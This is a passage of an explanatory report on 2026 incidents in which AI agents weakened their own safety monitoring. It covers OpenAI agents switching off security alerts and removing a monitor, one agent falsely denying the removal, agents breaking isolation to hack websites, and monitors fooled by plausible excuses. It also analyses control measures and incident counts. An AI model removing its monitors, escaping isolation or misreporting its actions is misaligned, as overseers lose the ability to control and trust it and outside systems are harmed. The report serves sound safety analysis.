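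This is a problem for safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to hide its plans. Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview focused on the model's ability to reason unreadably, keep secrets and act with good judgement. A model that writes down a bad excuse and believes it, or at least acts on it, may need none of these abilities. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that reads reasoning needs to check the excuse against the facts, which is much harder than looking for an admission of bad intent.

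### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two more incidents, both from ordinary coding work inside the company. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the first to 3 October. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. While repairing a testing system, it treated those instructions as a reason to switch off alerts to the company's security team. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed its own monitor while changing a program to match another version, and had then told the programmer that it had not.

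In both cases, monitoring was active until the agents weakened it. Nobody has reported any damage. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that each agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguard but interpreted a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation yet. It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

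A useful test would compare how often the agents remove monitors and other components when an instruction seems to allow it. If the agents were only overzealous, they should remove a logging tool or a spelling checker about as readily as a monitor. Removing monitors much more often would suggest evasion. The false denial is suspicious, but a model can also misreport its work by mistake.

Neither agent needed much ability, because a system that can edit ordinary code can remove a monitor that is part of the code it has permission to edit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much better hackers than this required. OpenAI could fix the weakness by putting the monitor where agents have no access, and a more capable agent would then need to find a flaw in that arrangement. In October, METR reported finding gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

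### Accident, search or subversion

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents, which news reports often treat as one phenomenon, involved different failures and had a lack of monitoring in common. Some were chance failures in which the models were not isolated from the internet, so they needed no ability to get past that measure. Anthropic reported four incidents in which an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Meta made a similar error, and its model exploited a flaw at another company.

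| Incident | Safety measures in force | Reported harm | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by Anthropic's partner and Meta | Isolation, missing by mistake | Meta's model broke into another company's system | Chance failure |
| Hospital-bed data | The website's access controls, an automated grader | 24 years of data downloaded without permission | Deliberate subversion of the access controls, possibly after optimisation against graders |
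| Hugging Face | Isolation from the internet | Private data and login details exposed | Optimisation in training, then deliberate subversion of the isolation |
| AISI's test | Isolation from AISI's systems, human review by the project | None found | Attempted deliberate subversion of the human review |
| Alerts switched off at OpenAI | Security alerts | None reported | Misreading or deliberate subversion |
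| Monitor removed at OpenAI | Monitoring | None reported | Misreading or deliberate subversion |

The Hugging Face case counts as deliberate subversion because the agents worked hard to defeat their isolation, even though they were only trying to do well on an assigned test and had no known plan to oppose OpenAI. An agent can therefore work capably against one safety measure without being hostile to its developer in general.

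Google DeepMind monitored about a million coding-agent tasks and reported in June 2026 that most flagged events came from misreading or overeagerness, not hostile intent. That fits most of the incidents here and suggests that clearer instructions and better training could prevent many of them. It does not justify weaker defences, because an overeager agent trying to get past a barrier will use the same skills as a hostile one.

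### What the published cases leave out

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, sets out a voluntary process, so the company chooses which cases to publish. It had previously not disclosed that agents took over a German coding wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company left the case out because it resembled ones it had already shared. Leaving out similar cases is sensible if the aim is to illustrate the kinds of misbehaviour, but it makes the number of published cases almost useless as a measure of how common each kind is.

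The true number of cases is probably much larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported that outside researchers had also found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and on the University of New Mexico. The concentration of cases in May and June may partly reflect where OpenAI looked after the Hugging Face break-in.

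Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare how often different companies' models misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR could include only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so the counts depend partly on how much each company publishes, and a company that published nothing would have no incidents listed.

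Calculating how often incidents occur also requires knowing how many tasks went normally. Anthropic searched its records for more cases like its four and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic found none as severe. AiNews reported that OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of pieces of work over about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest alert, which is for cases such as coherent scheming.

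These totals suggest that serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary work, at least of the kinds that the reviewers can recognise. They say much less about successful concealment. If a monitor recognised only one scheming conversation in ten, and ten took place, it would miss all of them with probability

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35%.

To interpret a count of zero, a developer therefore needs to know how often the monitor catches planted misbehaviour.
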